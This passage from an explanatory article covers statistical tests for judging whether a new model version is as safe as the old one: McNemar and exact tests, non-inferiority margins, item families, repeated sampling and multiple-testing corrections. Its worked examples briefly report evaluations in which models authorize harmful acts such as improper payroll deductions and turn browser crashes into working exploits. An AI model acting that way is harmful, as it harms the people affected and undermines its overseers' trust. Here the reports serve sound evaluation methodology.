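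Even a very large benchmark can produce a borderline case. Kotawala compared the open models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning test with 10,042 questions. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The p-value is 0.049 by the uncorrected McNemar test and 0.054 by the exact test. Which side of 0.05 the result falls on should not matter much. Detecting a gap this size with 80 percent power would take about 20,000 questions by the sample-size formula, twice as many as HellaSwag has.

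Kotawala applied the same check to 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, and in 11 of them the benchmark had too few items for the observed gap. On MMLU-Pro, this was true of 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, and the number rose when Kotawala allowed for related questions or continuous updating. The running example also has too few items by this measure, with 300 instead of the 428 needed for its observed gap.

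The simulations leave the question open for very rare failures, because the simulated models failed at least 10 percent of the items. Two models with 90 percent accuracy would disagree on more than 40 of the 500 items, even at the highest correlation that Kotawala used, whereas two versions of a well-behaved model might disagree on only three of 300. If the versions are equally safe and have a 1 percent chance of disagreeing on each of the 300 items, the false-positive rate is 0.2 percent for the exact test, 0.9 percent for the mid-p test and 3.0 percent for the uncorrected McNemar test. But the uncorrected test's rate is 12.5 percent when the versions disagree on exactly four items.

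The tests differ just as much in power. If the old version never fails and the new one fails on 1 percent of prompts, the exact test detects the change 8 percent of the time, the mid-p test 18 percent and the uncorrected test 35 percent. The approximate tests do better only because the mid-p test rejects after five failures and the uncorrected test after four, while the exact test requires six.

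## Does a non-significant result show that the new version is no less safe?

A non-significant result does not show that the new version is as safe as the old one, because the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. On a benchmark of five prompts, the result would be non-significant even if the new version failed every prompt and the old one failed none.

Larger benchmarks have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose that 4 of 300 items fail only on the new version and 4 fail only on the old. The exact p-value is 1, the highest possible, but the standard error of the gap is about 0.94 points, so an approximate 95 percent interval runs from −1.85 to +1.85 points. If the old version fails on 2 percent of prompts, the data are compatible with the new version failing on 3.5 percent. If 11 items fail only on the new version and 4 only on the old, the result is still not significant,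 but the interval reaches 4.9 points.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse and asks whether the data can rule that out. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate that would still count as no worse. The hypotheses are then

null: new failure rate − old failure rate ≥ margin

alternative: new failure rate − old failure rate < margin.

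*Exact-corrected confidence interval for risk difference in noninferiority binomial trials* (2021) sets out the same pair of hypotheses for medical trials with a bad outcome, such as the return of a cancer. With these hypotheses, a false positive means accepting a version that is worse by at least the margin. A small benchmark also makes the new version less likely to be accepted, because it can rule out only large differences.

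The simplest way to run the test is to check whether the upper end of a confidence interval is below the margin. A 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent beyond each end, so it gives a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level. A 90 percent interval gives one at the 5 percent level. In the 4–4 example, the 95 percent interval ends at 1.85 points, so the new version narrowly meets a 2-point margin but doesn't meet a 1-point one. The 90 percent interval ends at 1.55 points, which gives the same results. The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose one just above the end of the interval to make the new version pass.

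A margin of 2 percentage points would allow a failure rate of 2 percent to nearly double, but a narrower margin requires many more prompts. If two versions are equally safe and 5 percent of items are discordant, a developer needs about 770 prompts for an 80 percent chance of meeting a 2-point margin at the one-sided 5 percent level, and about 3,100 for a 1-point margin.

An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than the margin in both directions. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one against an increase and one against a decrease. A developer who only wants to avoid a less safe model needs just the test against an increase.

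### A 2-point margin in practice

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used equivalence tests to compare six models' safety scores with and without scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. Gringras preregistered a margin of 2 points, the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. A scaffold counted as equivalent to direct use if the 90 percent interval for the change in score lay entirely within 2 points of zero.

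Four of the comparisons show that whether a difference is significant is a separate question from whether the results are equivalent. ReAct lets the model reason and use tools in a loop, map-reduce splits the task into parts, and the multi-agent scaffold adds a critic. The sycophancy items test whether a model changes its opinions to please the user, and BBQ tests for social bias.

| Comparison with direct use | Change in safe responses (points) | 90% interval | Significant change? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
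|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all four benchmarks | −0.8 | −1.19 to −0.30 | yes | yes |
| ReAct, sycophancy | +0.28 | −1.13 to +1.70 | no | yes |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.24 | −1.54 to +2.07 | no | no |
| Multi-agent, BBQ | −7.55 | −8.58 to −6.48 | yes | no |

The sycophancy results for ReAct and map-reduce look almost the same, and neither is significant. But only the ReAct result shows equivalence, because the map-reduce interval extends 0.07 points beyond the equivalence margin. These intervals are based on nearly 2,500 responses per condition, many more than most safety benchmarks can provide.

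An average over several benchmarks can also meet the margin when the individual benchmarks do not. Over all four benchmarks, the multi-agent scaffold was equivalent to direct use, although it lowered the BBQ score by 7.55 points and raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by 4.13. Only four of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks met the margin. Gringras also notes that 2 points means something different for a model that is safe 98 percent of the time than for one that is safe 70 percent of the time. Direct use was safe about 76 percent of the time in this study, so the same margin would be much looser for the versions in the running example, relative to their number of failures.

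### Why sign flips cannot test a margin

With graded scores, the sign-flip test can sometimes test for a specific nonzero difference. If the update adds the same amount to every item's score, the developer can subtract that amount from each difference and flip the signs of what remains.

This doesn't work for pass-or-fail scores. Wilson (2026) points out in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* that a constant nonzero effect would force every unit to have the same outcome without the treatment. Here, the old version would have to pass every item and the new version fail every one. A real increase of 2 points comes from a few items that change from pass to fail, while most stay the same.

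A developer who subtracts the margin anyway can get absurd results. Suppose the two versions agree on all 300 items and the margin is a hundredth of a percentage point. Every adjusted difference is then the same negative number. Only one of the 2^300 sign patterns gives a total that low, so the one-sided p-value is 1/2^300. The test seems to rule out an increase of one failure per 10,000 prompts, even though the developer tried only 300.

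Wilson's own method still relies on randomization but doesn't assume a constant effect. It considers every pattern of individual effects that adds up to the hypothesized total, and rejects the total only if it can reject every pattern. In Wilson's example, a coin toss decides which member of each of 1,000 pairs gets a treatment. Only the treated member succeeds in 70 pairs, only the untreated one in 30, both in 100 and neither in 800. The ordinary one-sided McNemar p-value is about 0.00004. But the treatment could also have had no net effect on the treated members if it caused 100 successes and prevented 100 others. In the pattern that is hardest to reject, the treatment caused the treated member's success in all 100 pairs where both succeeded, and prevented the treated member's success in 100 of the 800 pairs where neither succeeded. Without treatment, 300 pairs would then have been discordant,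 split 170 to 130, and the p-value is 0.012.

Wilson proves that this worst pattern can be found directly, so testing each hypothesis takes only one binomial calculation. Repeating the calculation for other totals, and for the untreated members, gives an exact confidence set for the average effect. Like the theorem by Sudijono and colleagues, the method assumes that a coin toss assigns the treatment within each pair and that the outcomes are fixed, so it applies only partly to language models.

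### No failures in 300 prompts

If the items are a random sample of independent prompts, we can compute exact bounds without sign flips. In the simplest case, the new version is safe on all 300 items. The usual normal interval then has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty, as Bowyer and colleagues stress.

If the true failure rate is r, the probability of no failures in 300 prompts is (1 − r)^300. This is 5 percent when r is 0.99 percent, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately the same bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is slightly higher, at 1.2 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. At a true rate of 1 percent, a million similar prompts would produce about 10,000 failures, so finding none in 300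 may not reassure the developer of a widely used model very much.

An increase in the failure rate can't be larger than the new version's own failure rate, so the same bound applies to both. If the new version passes all 300 prompts, the results rule out an increase of more than about 1 percentage point, however the old version did. If the old version also passes every prompt, the McNemar p-value is 1, which doesn't show this limit on its own.

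When there are some failures, the increase in the failure rate still can't exceed the share of prompts that fail only on the new version. With 4 such prompts in 300, the exact one-sided 95 percent upper limit on that share is about 3.0 percent, which gives a limit of about 3.0 points on the increase. This limit is higher than it needs to be because it ignores the 4 prompts that failed only on the old version.

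### Exact tests for matched pairs

Better exact tests use both discordant counts, but a margin alone doesn't determine how likely each table is. The failure rate increases by 2 points if 2 percent of prompts fail only on the new version and none fail only on the old, but also if 5 percent fail only on the new and 3 percent only on the old. The observed difference varies much more from sample to sample in the second case.

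Unconditional exact tests can deal with this by taking the worst case over all rates of discordance. *Exact unconditional tests for testing non-inferiority in matched-pairs design* (Sidik, 2003) shows that the search can be reduced to a single unknown, without also trying every increase above the margin. Sidik also found that the usual large-sample test can have a false-positive rate above its stated level.

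In *A more powerful exact test of noninferiority from binary matched-pairs data* (2008), Lloyd and Moldovan gained power by estimating the unknown rate to get an approximate p-value, then searching for the worst case of that p-value. Their *Constructing More Powerful Exact Tests of Equivalence from Binary Matched Pairs* (2011) covers equivalence tests.

For the underlying statistic, Lloyd and Moldovan recommend the score statistic proposed by Nam. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes Nam's test as a standard for planning the sample size of paired studies, and notes that intervals derived by Tango always agree with it. The statistic measures how far the observed gap is from the margin, using a standard error calculated as if the true increase were equal to the margin. For the 4–4 table and a 2-point margin, it works like this:

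1. If the increase were exactly 2 points, the best-fitting rates would be 2.86 percent of prompts failing only on the new version and 0.86 percent only on the old.
2. Those rates imply a standard error of about 1.11 points.
3. The observed gap is zero, which is 2/1.11 = 1.81 standard errors below the margin, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.035.

The new version therefore meets the margin at the 5 percent level but not at the 2.5 percent level. Tango's 95 percent interval ends at 2.2 points. The simpler interval ended too low, at 1.85, because its standard error was calculated from the observed table, which has fewer discordant items than we would expect if the true increase were 2 points. Nam's calculation is still a large-sample approximation, and with only eight discordant items, a developer who wants a guarantee should use one of the exact tests.

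### Odds are not a gap in failure rates

The exact McNemar test has a confidence interval, but it describes only the discordant items. In the running example, 12 of the 15 discordant items count against the new version. The exact 95 percent interval for the underlying share of discordant items that count against it runs from 0.52 to 0.96. If the true share were 0.52, a result of 12 or more out of 15 would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 0.96, a result of 12 or fewer would be equally rare.

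Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, converts such shares into odds by dividing the share by one minus the share. The interval for the odds that a discordant item counts against the new version then runs from about 1.08 to 22. It excludes 1, which agrees with the p-value of 0.035. Fay's software offers three kinds of exact interval, and only the default "central" one limits the error at each end to 2.5 percent. A non-inferiority claim depends on one end alone, so the developer should use the central interval.

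Odds of 22 compare the two versions and don't measure how often the new one fails. Fay shows that if each prompt has its own difficulty and the update multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor on every prompt, the odds among discordant items equal that factor. With a factor of 4, a prompt that used to fail 0.1 percent of the time now fails 0.4 percent of the time, while one that failed 30 percent of the time now fails 63 percent. Real updates that make failure less likely on some prompts and more likely on others don't have a single factor. For randomly drawn items, the odds are then the rate of new-only failures divided by the rate of old-only failures.

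To get the gap in failure rates, the developer also needs to know how often the versions disagree:

gap = discordance rate × (odds − 1) / (odds + 1).

At odds of 4, the gap is 3 points if 5 percent of prompts are discordant, but only 0.3 points if 0.5 percent are.

Putting the observed discordance rate of 5 percent into this formula turns the odds of 1.08 to 22 into a gap of 0.2 to 4.6 points, but this ignores the uncertainty in the rate, which is estimated from 15 items. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, also warns that the "exact" conditional interval can be effectively one-sided. For example, if six items are discordant and all six count against the new version, the interval for the share of discordant items that count against it is 0.54 to 1, and the formula gives a gap of 0.2 to 2.0 points. The upper end equals the observed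 gap, so the interval excludes any larger gap. This is a serious flaw for a non-inferiority test, which relies on the upper end. The R function *mcnemarExactDP*, by Fay and Lumbard, provides an interval for the difference in rates that is designed to agree with the exact McNemar test.

### What a Bayesian interval adds

A developer would probably prefer to know how likely it is that the new version is less safe. Under certain assumptions, a Bayesian interval provides this kind of probability, which a confidence interval does not. To calculate one, we start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rates before we see the data, and update it with the results. If the assumptions hold, the true gap between the failure rates has a 95 percent probability of lying in a 95 percent interval.

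The same calculation gives the probability that the increase is smaller than the margin, which is more informative than the p-value of 1 for the 4–4 table. Under a simple model with a uniform prior over the table's four cells, that probability is about 97 percent for a margin of 2 points and about 84 percent for a margin of 1 point.

The paired method of Bowyer and colleagues uses a more elaborate model, which makes the same assumptions as their simulations. Each version's accuracy has its own uniform prior, and the two versions' results are usually positively correlated. The program draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights each by how probable the table would be if that value were true.

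A uniform prior makes implausible assumptions about two versions of a well-behaved model, even though it sounds neutral. It implies only a 4 percent chance that their failure rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, and a 1 in 400 chance that both are below 5 percent. Several hundred results remove most of the prior's influence, but it still matters when failures are rare. After no failures in 300 prompts, a uniform prior gives a 95 percent upper limit of 0.99 percent for the failure rate. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent and gives a limit of 0.64 percent.

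To see what happens when the prior is wrong, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior but simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly. The Bayesian intervals generally covered the truth at least as often as intervals based on the normal approximation. They are wary of more informative priors, which give shorter intervals but can be arbitrary. In a safety comparison, a prior based on the old version's good record also partly assumes that the new version is just as safe, which is what the developer is trying to show.

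### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

This question matters for regulation as well as statistics. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives developers lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. They do not have to bring in independent external evaluators for the risk concerned. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates AI models, also drops the full six-monthly reassessment if the model qualifies for every identified risk. The code is voluntary and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may indicate what other countries will come to expect.

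To qualify, a model has to meet three conditions for a given risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model's scores on relevant benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities are all no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
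- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

The benchmarks in the second condition measure what a model can do, so a higher score is worse. Results on 300 safety prompts, like those in the running example, are mainly relevant to the third condition.

The code requires developers to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so a developer can't use a non-significant test to argue that there is no "known" difference. Under that rule, a noisier benchmark should make the claim harder to support, but it also makes a non-significant result easier to get. The phrase "margin of error" is less helpful, because a developer could take it to mean the benchmark's own error bar and then use a small benchmark to excuse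 a large increase. The word "negligible" and the required safety margin both count against that reading.

A non-inferiority test fits the code much better, because it supports the claim only if the data rule out an increase as large as the margin. But the code doesn't specify a test, a confidence level or how many points would count as negligible. With the 4–4 table, a developer could say that the failure rate on such prompts had probably risen by less than about 2 points, but would still have to explain why an increase of that size would not be material.

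## What if items are related, sampled repeatedly or split into many categories?

Every p-value so far relies on the assumption that the 300 items are independent pieces of evidence, which is false for many safety benchmarks. An author may rephrase one risky scenario thirty times, or a developer may send each prompt to the model a hundred times. The relabeled units must be independent, so if a group of results tends to move together, the analyst has to swap the version labels on the whole group at once.

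### Related items

Suppose a benchmark has 10 scenarios with 30 paraphrases each. The paraphrases of each scenario form an item family, a group of items that share a template, scenario or source and so tend to fail together. The update changes the model's behaviour on three scenarios, and each change affects all 30 paraphrases. Each change is equally likely to make the model safer or less safe, so average safety across scenarios of this kind stays the same.

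Three changes can't cancel out, because either all three go the same way and the discordant items split 90 to 0, or two go one way and one goes the other and the items split 60 to 30. Flipping the 90 discordant items separately gives a p-value of about 0.002 even for the 60 to 30 split. The test therefore always rejects, so its false-positive rate as a test of average safety is 100 percent. Most of the sign patterns it uses give splits like 47 to 43, which can't occur when all the paraphrases of a scenario change together.

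The correct test adds up the differences within each family and flips the sign of each family's total. Three family totals, each 30 in size, have eight possible sign patterns. For the 60–30 split, every pattern is at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 1. For the 90–0 split, only two patterns are, so p = 2/8 = 0.25.

The number of families now limits how small the p-value can be, as the number of discordant items did before. With G families, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2^(1−G), or about 0.002 for ten families, however many paraphrases each one contains. Families whose total is zero don't count toward G, so at least six families must have nonzero totals for a result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

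If the items in the running example were related, the p-value could rise from 0.035 to 0.31. Suppose the 15 discordant items come from six families, with totals of 5, 4, 2, 1, −2 and −1. The overall total is still 9. It would be 15 if all six family totals were positive, so it is 9 or more only when the negative family totals add up to −3 or higher. Ten of the 64 possible sign patterns meet this condition, and their ten mirror images give totals of −9 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 20/64, or 0.31.

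Whether to flip items separately or as whole families depends on the claim. If the developer claims only that behaviour changed on these 300 prompts, and each response is a separate random draw, flipping items separately is correct even for paraphrases. In the first example, behaviour did change on 90 prompts. The developer needs to flip whole families when the claim is about scenarios outside the benchmark.

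*FDE-Bench* flips whole families of tasks for this reason. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 75.0 percent of the benchmark's 136 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 72.8 percent, a gap of three tasks. The test over the 14 families gave a p-value of 0.59.

### What family totals cost

When the test flips whole families of related items, equal average safety no longer guarantees symmetric differences, as it does for randomly drawn pass-or-fail items. The total difference can be +9 in one rare family and −1 in many others, so the test can give false reassurance, as it can with severity scores. It is still exact for testing whether the two versions behave identically, but only approximate for testing whether they are equally safe on average.

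One way to restore the exact guarantee is to pick one item at random from each family before looking at the marks, and run the exact McNemar test on those items alone. The test then applies to the average over families, with each family weighted equally. With 10 families, though, this leaves only 10 items, so the test has very little power.

The approximation can be good when there are many families or when there are a few large ones. For many families, *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) proves a large-sample result for flipping the signs of whole clusters of regression errors, which roughly requires that no cluster dominates the others. For a few large families, Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that a cluster's average is nearly normal if its observations are only weakly related. The average is then nearly symmetric around zero,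 provided that its true value is zero in every cluster. Several hundred varied prompts about fraud might be weakly related enough, unlike thirty paraphrases of one scenario.

### Choosing the families

Kotawala shows how much the grouping can matter. On the assumption that questions are independent, MMLU-Pro was too small to resolve the observed gap in four of the nine comparisons between neighbouring models. Kotawala then treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as families and multiplied the number of questions required by the design effect,

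1 + (average family size − 1) × ICC,

where ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar the paired differences are within a subject. The subjects average 859 questions, so even a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the requirement. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was 0.036, and the requirement rose from about 430 questions to 13,621, more than the 12,032 available. The number of unresolved comparisons rose from four to six.

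The count was four again with random groups, five when each subject was split in half, and all nine when questions were grouped by difficulty. None of these counts is correct in itself. The fourth model beat the fifth by 6.6 points, and that lead is not in doubt for questions from these 14 subjects. The correction for subjects is for judging whether the lead would hold up on a different set of subjects, which may not matter to a reader.

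In a safety benchmark, the natural families are usually groups of items that share a template, a source document or a seed scenario. The developer should fix these families before seeing the results. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) offers a test of whether clusters are independent of each other, and recommends using it only to check clusters that have already been chosen. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests reporting the ordinary and clustered results side by side, since the difference between them shows how much the clustering matters.

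### Many responses to each prompt

Repeated sampling raises the same issue, because 100 responses to one prompt are not equivalent to one response to each of 100 prompts. The two ways to relabel the responses test different hypotheses.

The first is to pool both versions' responses to a prompt and shuffle the version labels among them. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same shuffle to compare a model's responses to a prompt with its responses to an altered copy. The shuffle is valid under the hypothesis that the two distributions of responses are identical, which the paper calls the strict null hypothesis. With many prompts, the analyst shuffles the labels within each prompt and adds up the gaps, which tests whether the versions behave identically on these particular prompts.

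The second is to average the responses to each prompt, so that each prompt contributes one mean difference, and then flip the signs of those differences. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which compares language models with people, uses this method with 20,000 random sign patterns. The test supports a claim about the population the prompts came from, with the same reservation about symmetry as for family totals.

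A single prompt shows the contrast. Suppose the old version fails it in 2 of 20 responses and the new version in 9 of 20. Shuffling the 40 responses gives p = 0.031, which is fair evidence that the new version is more likely to fail this prompt. As evidence about prompts in general it is worth almost nothing. There is one mean difference to flip, both signs give the same absolute value, and p = 1. (With one response per version, shuffling within a prompt is the same as flipping its sign, so the earlier sections did not have to choose between the two tests.)

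Extra responses help with the wider claim by making each prompt's mean difference more precise, but only more prompts can reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between prompts.

Researchers who treat repeated responses to the same prompt as independent will get p-values that are too small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this mistake by averaging within each prompt before any test. For one set of measurements, it had 670 responses per condition but had not kept the individual judgments, so it cautiously calculated the intervals as if there were 52 observations, one for each prompt.

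### Ten prompts and 2,460 responses

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) used both kinds of test on one data set in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an openly available model, to follow different written constitutions. The "virtuous" constitution encourages autonomy and good character, while the "subordinate" one encourages obedience to human authority. In one evaluation, each of ten prompts gave the model a chance to authorize a harmful act, such as an improper payroll deduction. Each model answered each prompt 240 or 270 times, giving 2,460 responses per model.

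The subordinate model authorized the act in 63.0 percent of its responses and the virtuous model in 8.5 percent. Del Pinal and colleagues treated the responses within each prompt as independent draws and compared them with a chi-squared or Fisher's exact test. For the pooled result, they used the prompt as the unit of analysis, because "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations". A paired t-test on the ten differences gave a p-value of 0.0000003.

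All ten differences have the same sign, so the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. This is the smallest value it can give with ten prompts, and it would be the same if the gap were 5 points on every prompt. The t-test gives a much smaller p-value because it assumes the ten differences come from a normal distribution. With an average gap of more than 50 points, the conclusion is hardly in doubt, but ten prompts can't support a p-value in the millionths without an assumption of that kind.

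On a prompt about a drug launch, the virtuous model authorized the act in 48.3 percent of responses, compared with 37.1 percent for a model trained on a bare instruction to be virtuous (p = 0.013). On the payroll prompt, the virtuous model had the lower rate, 4.1 percent compared with 9.3 percent (p = 0.016). The pooled rates were 8.5 percent for the virtuous model and 8.7 percent for the other. A t-test on the ten differences gave a p-value of 0.91, and a sign-flip test gives 0.94. The two models may well behave differently on particular prompts, but there is no sign that either is safer on average.

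For a claim about the constitutions themselves, the unit would change again, to the training run, because another run on the same constitution might have turned out differently. The analyst would have to relabel training runs, and on this base model there is only one for each constitution at each amount of training.

### 245 exploits against 221

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a comparison that needs the same treatment, but it can't be done from the published figures. The evaluation measures whether a model can turn known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits, so success is a bad sign for safety. Anthropic ran five trials on each of 50 crash categories. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of the 250 trials, and its predecessor, Mythos 5, in 221.

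If all 500 trials were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.00002. As evidence about these 50 categories that is reasonable, since differences in difficulty between categories make the gap less variable than the test assumes. A claim about Firefox crashes more generally has to use the 50 categories as its units, and its p-value depends on how the failures fall among them. The text gives only the totals, which are compatible with very different answers:

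- The failures could overlap so that Mythos 5.1 does better by one trial in each of 24 categories and the models tie in the rest. Then p = 2/2^24, or about 0.0000001.
- Mythos 5 could have all its 29 failures in six categories, and Mythos 5.1 its 5 failures in a seventh. The category totals are then 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and −5. Of the 128 sign patterns, 16 are at least as extreme, so p = 0.125.

A table with the two counts for each category would resolve this, but the categories might still not be independent. The task includes surveying the available crashes and picking one to develop, so trials that start from different categories could exploit the same bug.

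### Many harm categories

Developers also split a benchmark by type of harm, because a stable total can hide a serious decline in one category. Testing 12 categories gives 12 chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and each had a false-positive rate of exactly 5 percent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46 percent.

The simplest remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 categories, each p-value must be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value, which occurs when all discordant items go against the same version, is 0.0078 with eight discordant items and 0.0039 with nine. A category therefore needs at least nine discordant items to reach significance, and the running example has only 15 in the whole benchmark.

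Holm's correction is never less powerful and gives the same guarantee:

1. Sort the 12 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is above its threshold. Only the categories before it are significant.

To see why this works, suppose that *k* of the 12 null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure first rejects a true hypothesis, it can have rejected at most the 12 − *k* false ones, so its threshold at that step is at most 0.05/*k*. It can therefore reject a true hypothesis only if at least one of the *k* has a p-value of 0.05/*k* or less, which happens with probability at most *k* × 0.05/*k*, or 5 percent. This bound holds even if the categories aren't independent.

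Results from Del Pinal and colleagues illustrate Holm's correction. They compared smaller virtuous and subordinate models on 240 HarmBench prompts in six categories and reported uncorrected p-values. The smallest, 0.00002 for misinformation, is well below Holm's first threshold of 0.0083. The next, 0.011 for cybercrime, is just above the second threshold of 0.010, so it is not significant after correction.

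That second verdict is less certain than it looks, because the tests treated the two models' results as independent samples although both models answered the same prompts. On the 52 cybercrime prompts, the virtuous model failed once and the subordinate model ten times. The published rates don't show whether the virtuous model's one failure was on a prompt that the subordinate model also failed. If it was, the discordant items split 9 to 0 and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.004, which passes. If it wasn't, the split is 10 to 1 and p is 0.012, which doesn't pass.

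Corrections also require a larger benchmark. For Kotawala's 40 leaderboard comparisons, the Bonferroni correction multiplied the number of questions needed by about 2.1.

### Leaving out hopeless categories

In a safety benchmark, most categories may have too few discordant items to ever reach significance. The statistician Robert Tarone pointed out in 1990 that such categories need not count towards the correction for multiple testing, because they can't produce a false positive.

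Suppose the 15 discordant items in the running example are split into eight in self-harm, three in fraud and one in each of four other categories, with none in the remaining six. All eight self-harm items count against the new version, which gives a p-value of 0.0078. This is not significant after Bonferroni's or Holm's correction for 12 categories. But a category needs at least six discordant items to reach the 0.05 level, and only self-harm has that many. Tarone's method therefore tests only self-harm, at the full 5 percent level, and the decline in safety on self-harm items is significant.

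When several categories could reach significance, the method finds the smallest whole number *k* for which at most *k* categories can reach 0.05/*k*, and tests those categories at that level. The selection has to depend only on each category's number of discordant items, which gives no information about which version they count against. Leaving out categories because their splits look even would invalidate the guarantee.

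### Several scores for one response

A grader may also give each response several scores, such as one for violence and one for privacy. These scores are often related, since a very harmful response may do badly on all of them. Bonferroni's correction doesn't account for this and can be stricter than necessary. A better method is to relabel all the scores together. The analyst flips the signs of all an item's differences at once, recomputes the total for every score, and records the largest absolute total. Ritzwoller and colleagues note that the sign-flip argument extends to lists of numbers, provided that flipping every sign in the list leaves its distribution unchanged.

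Suppose the new version does worse on violence on all six prompts. On privacy it does worse on four, better on one and equally well on the last. If worse counts as +1 and better as −1, the totals are 6 for violence and 3 for privacy. There are 64 sign patterns, and the largest absolute total reaches 6 in only two of them, because the privacy total cannot exceed 5. The corrected p-value for violence is 2/64, or 0.031, the same as if violence had been the only score. Bonferroni's correction would have doubled it to 0.0625.

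Comparing each score's total with this distribution of maximums keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, even if some of the scores really changed. Including a score that changed can only raise the maximum, which makes it harder for the others to reach significance. If the scores have different ranges, the analyst should first divide each total by the square root of the sum of its squared differences, so that a 0-to-100 score doesn't dominate the maximum over a pass-or-fail one.

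### Repeated looks

The guarantee covers a single p-value calculated from a set of items fixed in advance. A developer who adds prompts in weekly batches and tests after each one, stopping as soon as the result is significant, has many chances to get a false positive. If the versions are equally safe and the developer tests after every new discordant item, the chance of at least one p-value at or below 0.05 is 8 percent by the fifteenth discordant item and 13 percent by the thirtieth. Without a limit on the number of tests, this chance approaches 100 percent.

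For a few planned looks, Bonferroni's correction is enough. With two looks, each gets a level of 2.5 percent. For an unlimited number, the developer needs an anytime-valid test, whose false-positive rate holds no matter when the developer decides to stop. Kotawala describes one for paired pass-or-fail results. If *b* discordant items so far count against the new version and *c* against the old, the statistic is

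e = average over θ of θ^b × (1 − θ)^c / (1/2)^(b+c),

where θ takes the values 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, leaving out 0.5.

The value *e* can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each discordant item that the coin is biased, spreading the money evenly over all those possible biases. If the coin is fair, the bets neither gain nor lose money on average, so the expected value of *e* stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that *e* ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every item and reject as soon as *e* reaches 20.

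This test is stricter, however. If every discordant item goes against the new version, the test needs eight such items instead of six to find a significant difference. The running example's 12–3 split gives an *e* of about 4.6, well below the threshold of 20. Even a 13–2 split falls just short, at 19.9. In Kotawala's simulations, the test needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many items as a single planned test. On MMLU-Pro, the stricter threshold raised the number of unresolved comparisons from four to five.

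Testing successive checkpoints of a model in training is a different problem, because each checkpoint is a new version with its own null hypothesis. If the developer plans ten checkpoints, Holm's correction for ten tests works, but again no result can be significant unless at least one checkpoint has nine or more discordant items. If the number of checkpoints is open-ended, the developer can divide the 5 percent significance level in advance, such as by giving 2.5 percent to the first checkpoint, 1.25 percent to the second and half the previous share to each one after that, but the later tests soon have almost no power.

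Developers often save money by comparing every checkpoint with the same stored responses from the old version. If the old version did unusually well on that run by chance, all the checkpoints will look worse. The corrections still limit the chance of any false positive, since they don't assume independence, but five significant results may all reflect one lucky run. Drawing fresh responses from the old version for each comparison avoids this.

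## What if the items were chosen because one version failed them?

Stored responses can distort the comparison more when they are also used to choose the benchmark's prompts. Developers have good reason to collect prompts that a model has already failed, because ordinary traffic contains so few. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056 percent of the model's replies in ordinary conversations would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy. At that rate, 300 random prompts have only a 15 percent chance of producing at least one failure. A benchmark of known failures gives far more data, but it favours the new version if all the failures came from the old one.

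### Counting the same failures twice

Suppose the developer in the running example keeps only the six prompts that the old version failed. The new version failed three of them, so it seems twice as safe, although it failed two and a half times as often on all 300 prompts. Keeping only the 15 prompts that the new version failed makes it seem less safe than it is. All 12 discordant items then count against the new version, and p = 2/4,096, or 0.0005.

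In each of these subsets, all nonzero differences must have the same sign. For example, if the old version failed every item, the difference on an item can be −1 or 0 but never +1. Flipping a −1 to +1 then produces data that the developer could not have observed, so the invariance condition fails.

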